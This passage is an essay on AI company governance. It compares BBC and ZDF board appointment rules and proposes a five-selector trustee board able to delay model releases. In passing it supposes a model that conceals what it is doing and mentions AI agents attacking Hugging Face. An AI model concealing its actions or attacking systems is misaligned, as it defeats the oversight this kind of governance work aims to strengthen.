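The model also assumes that each of the five bodies is as hard to capture as the single body was, but smaller or more obscure bodies might be easier to capture. If each had a 33% chance of capture, the five-body board would be about as likely to have a captured majority as a board appointed by a single body with a 20% chance. If each had a chance above 50%, dividing the appointments would make a captured majority more likely than giving them all to one body with that same chance.

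Nobody has measured the chance of capture at a real trust, so the 20% is only an illustration. The model treats captured trustees as a bloc, although one who serves investors and one who serves a ministry may vote against each other. It also leaves out persuasion and empty seats. A single captured trustee who prepares better than her colleagues might win over two honest ones. If one of the five seats is vacant and a decision still takes three votes, two captured trustees can block it, and there is an 18% chance that at least two of the remaining four are captured.

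### The BBC's government appointees

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has a board with two kinds of appointee. The UK government's *BBC Charter* sets out its 14 seats.

| Seats | Number | Who chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | 1 | The government, after an open competition and a parliamentary hearing |
| Members for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 4 | The government, with the agreement of the devolved government for the last three |
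| Other non-executive members | 5 | The board |
| Director-general and three other executives | 4 | The board |

The government fills five of the 14 seats on the BBC board, all of them among the ten non-executive seats. The board fills the other nine, so it chooses a majority of its own members. Choosing the chair also gives the government some influence over those nine seats, because the chair leads the committee that proposes candidates for them. Ministers originally planned to fill a sixth seat, the deputy chair's, according to Clifford Chance's *BBC Charter renewal White Paper* (2016).

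Under the Charter, members may not take instructions from ministers or anyone else. Non-executives serve terms of up to four years and can normally serve a second. The government can dismiss its appointees early only if the culture secretary, after consulting the board, considers them "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job.

None of this kept the board out of party politics. Holyrood's *Former Tory adviser position on BBC board ‘untenable’* (2025) reports that the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned in November 2025 after a leaked memo criticized a program that had joined two separate parts of a Donald Trump speech. In *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*, Barnett (2025) blames the government's appointees for a split that left the BBC unable to defend itself or admit its mistake. He singles out Sir Robbie Gibb, a former communications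 director to the Conservative prime minister Theresa May.

Gibb told members of Parliament that talk of a boardroom coup was "complete nonsense" (Radio Royal, *Reports of BBC coup complete nonsense, board member tells MPs*). The chair, Samir Shah, wrote that Davie had the board's "unanimous" support (Cooper-Fiske, 2025, *BBC chairman Samir Shah says Tim Davie had board’s ‘unanimous’ support*). Both men had their own conduct to defend, and Barnett is a critic of the system that appointed them. But even on Barnett's account, five people could not have outvoted nine. They would have had an influence that vote counts don't measure, by arguing while the BBC needed a quick answer.

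The staff union Bectu demanded Gibb's removal, but the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, refused to review his membership. The Liberal Democrats objected in *Nandy has made the wrong choice on Robbie Gibb* (2025) that the Charter let the government sack him. The Charter allowed this only if Nandy believed that he met the test for dismissal, and disliking his politics would not have been enough. A rule that protects board members from ministers will sometimes protect a member whom much of the staff wants removed.

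In July 2026, Nandy told members of Parliament that she was keen to end the four political appointments to the BBC board other than the chair's, and would "almost certainly" pursue seats for BBC workers, according to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She wanted the government to keep choosing the chair because somebody has to answer to Parliament, which had summoned her in each crisis. In October, the committee called for an end to all political appointments to the board, according to the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). It also suggested that the BBC consider an independent process for choosing the chair, according to Cooper-Fiske's *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*. The government aimed to have its own proposals ready by the end of 2026, and the current Charter expires at the end of 2027.

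Media Reform Coalition (2026), a campaign group, wants an independent process for every seat the government now fills. It cites a BBC survey in which 43% of 872,000 respondents thought the BBC was effective at being independent from government. The respondents were BBC account holders who chose to take part, so the figure is only a rough guide to public opinion.

Agreeing that ministers should stop choosing the four members is easier than finding someone else to choose them. Nandy told the committee that she was still discussing who that should be. If the board filled those seats itself, it would choose 13 of its 14 members and be close to self-perpetuating.

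### Germany's one-third limit

Germany's constitutional court set a numerical limit on politicians' influence in a case about ZDF, a national broadcaster that the German states run under a joint treaty. In 2009 ZDF's 14-member Administrative Council refused to extend the contract of its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, though the director general wanted to keep him. An extension needed nine votes. The official reason was poor ratings for news programs, but most observers suspected political motives because Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse, led the opposition to Brender from within the council. Two states governed by the rival Social Democrats later challenged the treaty.

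The Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the ruling, *Applications for judicial review filed against the ZDF State Treaty successful* (2014), reports that politicians and officials held about 44% of the seats on ZDF's larger supervisory body, the Television Council, and six of the 14 on the Administrative Council. Some decisions needed the votes of three-fifths of the members, so they could block those decisions on either council without anyone else's support.

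The court reasoned that broadcasting freedom requires public broadcasters to reflect the full range of opinion in society. Politicians are part of that range, so they may have some seats, but they must not be able to use the broadcaster for their own or their party's ends. The court therefore limited members with ties to the state to a third of each council and committee.

It chose a strict limit partly because of "circles of friends," informal groups in which council members coordinated along party lines. The politicians came from 16 states, the federal government, the parties and local government, but these groups could unite many of them before a vote. Dividing appointments among several bodies offers less protection when the appointees coordinate, and a cap is one way to limit that problem. Under the cap, state-linked members can hold at most four seats on a 14-member council, two fewer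 than they would need to block a three-fifths vote.

Limiting the number of politicians would achieve little if they could choose everyone else. So the court also ruled that:

- ministers may not control the choice of the remaining members
- leading politicians may not fill those seats
- no member may be bound by instructions or dismissed without an important reason
- the public must be able to find out who the members are and, at least in substance, what they decided

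Another concern was that a fixed list of organizations entitled to appoint members would favor large, established groups and become outdated. The court told lawmakers to guard against this but let them decide how.

One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the ruling was too lenient. He wanted the councils to generally exclude ministers and other members of the executive, because broadcasters are supposed to scrutinize the executive. His objection is fairly strong in the case of an AI company that sells to the military, because a government appointee would be overseeing a supplier to her own government.

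The states signed a new treaty in June 2015 (Moritz, 2015), and Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* reports that the Television Council was to shrink from 77 members to 60 the following January. The BBC would have trouble complying with the German rules. The cap covers people with political jobs, so it might not apply to a retired executive whom ministers had picked, but the ban on ministers controlling the other seats probably would.

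### A mixed board for an AI company

A mixed board could have five trustees, as the LTBT is meant to. They would elect a majority of the company's directors, as the LTBT does, and could also delay a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. A different body would choose each trustee.

| Selector | Whom it would choose | How someone might capture it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A national academy of sciences | A specialist in AI safety | Research grants from AI companies |
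| A group of foreign academies | Someone from outside the United States | Pressure from their governments |
| A citizens' panel drawn by lot | Someone with experience of public service | A slanted list of candidates |
| The company's staff, without its founders and executives | An outsider whom staff would trust with a warning | Staff shareholdings, or loyalty to the founders |
| A state governor, with the legislature's consent | Someone with experience of regulation | Party politics, or fear of losing jobs and taxes |

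The academy's role would resemble that of the Danish academy that elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board. A state fills the government seat because a president might be able to dismiss a federal appointee at will, and because the federal government buys a lot of AI. That one seat in five is well below the German limit.

AI money could sway the academy, the staff and the state at the same time. This is the board's greatest weakness, because the table shows that the risk returns to 20% if three selectors are swayed together. Barring scientists with industry ties from the academy's vote might leave only the staff and the state exposed to the same pressure. In the simple model, that would cut the risk to about 10%, which is a better estimate of what this board could achieve than 5.8%.

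Each trustee would serve one five-year term, with one term ending every year. Trustees could not be reappointed, so they would have no reason to please their selectors near the end of their terms. Since trustees would not vote on each other's seats, three allies on the board could not take it over by filling vacancies as they arose. Each selector would also name a reserve to take the seat immediately if it fell vacant, so that nobody could weaken the board by delaying an appointment.

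The charter would list the grounds for removing a trustee, such as a hidden financial interest, a serious leak or three months of missed meetings. Three of the other four trustees would have to request the removal, and a judge would have to confirm it. The selectors, the company and its investors could not dismiss a trustee. The BBC's "unfit" test is too loose to copy, because the minister who applies it may also want the member removed.

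The trustees would hire their own staff, including a few people able to check the company's safety tests. The company would pay the trustees' budget three years in advance into an account it did not control, so managers could not retaliate for a difficult question by cutting the budget until long after they had answered it. If the budget were $20 million a year, the advance would be $60 million, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

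The BBC must publish its board's minutes, along with the reasons for important decisions and a summary of the evidence. An AI company's trustees could publish their votes and reasons within 30 days, and give details that might help criminals only to an attorney general. Each trustee would have to keep the company's secrets, even from the body that chose her, except that she could warn a named public official about a serious danger. A log of who opened each document would make leaks easier to trace, though it might discourage trustees from reading widely.

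Three votes would be enough for most decisions, but two trustees could delay a release for 14 days, once per model. Someone who wanted to prevent that delay would need to control four of the five seats, which would have a 0.7% chance of happening if the selectors were independent. The drawback is that two captured or mistaken trustees could impose a pointless delay. A company can usually tolerate a two-week delay, and it gives the other trustees time to study the evidence.

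### When investors want an early release

Suppose the company's testers want six more weeks to test a model that sometimes conceals what it is doing. A rival has just launched a similar model, and investors want this one on sale before they invest more. An employee warns the trustee whom the staff chose. She and the safety specialist order the 14-day delay, and the trustees' analysts examine the tests. On the last day, the two trustees need a third vote to extend the delay.

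The mixed board does better here than either existing arrangement. Anthropic's trustees might not be able to replace directors before the launch, and OpenAI's committee could halt it but may have no analysts of its own. Investors seeking to influence the mixed board would have to persuade three people who were appointed by different bodies and would not need reappointment.

Dividing the appointments doesn't protect trustees from pressure that reaches all of them at once. Without capturing any trustee, investors can tell the chief executive that their money depends on a March launch, and all five trustees will face that threat on the same day. Staff who own shares may add to the pressure, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, although they might give a fairer hearing to trustees they had helped to choose.

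The investors could also be right. If the rival is careless, a long delay may leave it with the most widely used model. A trustee who accepts this argument hasn't necessarily been captured, and her published reasons would let outsiders judge whether she had considered the testers' evidence.

### When a government demands a forbidden use

In the second hypothetical case, the Defense Department tells the company to drop its ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as it told Anthropic to do in February 2026. The company's mission clearly forbids this use, and no law requires the company to permit it. A director who wants to comply proposes a new policy.

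One of the five trustees is a state appointee, and the federal government has no vote. The trustees can publicly back the directors who refuse, and replace those who don't. They can also answer the charge that "unelected tech executives" are overruling the government better than a founder could, because a citizens' panel and an elected legislature helped choose them. Their answer is incomplete because the federal government, unlike one state and a panel of citizens, represents the whole country. People who think elected leaders should decide how an army fights will regard the trustees' refusal as a failure of the design.

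The government could also challenge the board's membership by objecting that the trustee chosen by foreign academies must not see military information. If she had to stand aside, the four remaining trustees could tie 2–2. The charter could let her reserve take her place for that decision, if the foreign academies had named an American reserve.

Even if the board were united in refusing a use of the model, the Pentagon could still cancel contracts and label the company a supply chain risk. Trustees can decide whether the company accepts those consequences, but they can't reduce them. If Congress passed a valid law requiring the use, the company would have to comply or stop offering the model, whatever its mission.

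### Where a single trust works better

Five trustees with different backers may fail to agree on a director. If two want a safety researcher, two want a former regulator and one wants a banker, no candidate has the three votes needed. A single trust whose members chose one another is less likely to split this way. If a seat on the company's board stays empty, the trustees could lose their majority there, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. Trustees with different backers would therefore need a runoff between the two leading candidates, and perhaps a rule that the old director stays until the runoff ends.

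A board appointed by several bodies would also be slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and five part-time trustees on several continents might need most of a weekend to arrange a call. One trustee could be on duty each week with the power to stop a test for 72 hours. This would be faster, but it would give one person a power the board was meant to divide. However, a mistaken three-day pause does little harm.

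A single trust may also hear more from executives. A chief executive whom the trustees consult about new members will probably speak more frankly to them than to a governor's appointee. A mixed board would depend more on formal rights to documents, which often leave out what worries people most.

Blurred responsibility is the hardest of these problems to fix. If the LTBT approved a terrible director, the public would know which group to blame, even though it could not remove its members. On a mixed board, each selector could say that it had chosen only one trustee, and each trustee could say that she had cast only one vote. Publishing the votes by name would make trustees answerable for how they voted. To make selectors answerable for their choices, each could question its trustee in public once a year, without giving her instructions, and then explain why it would or wouldn't choose the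 same kind of person again. Even if all five bodies had done a defensible job, nobody would answer for the board as a whole, which is why Nandy wants a minister to keep choosing the BBC's chair.
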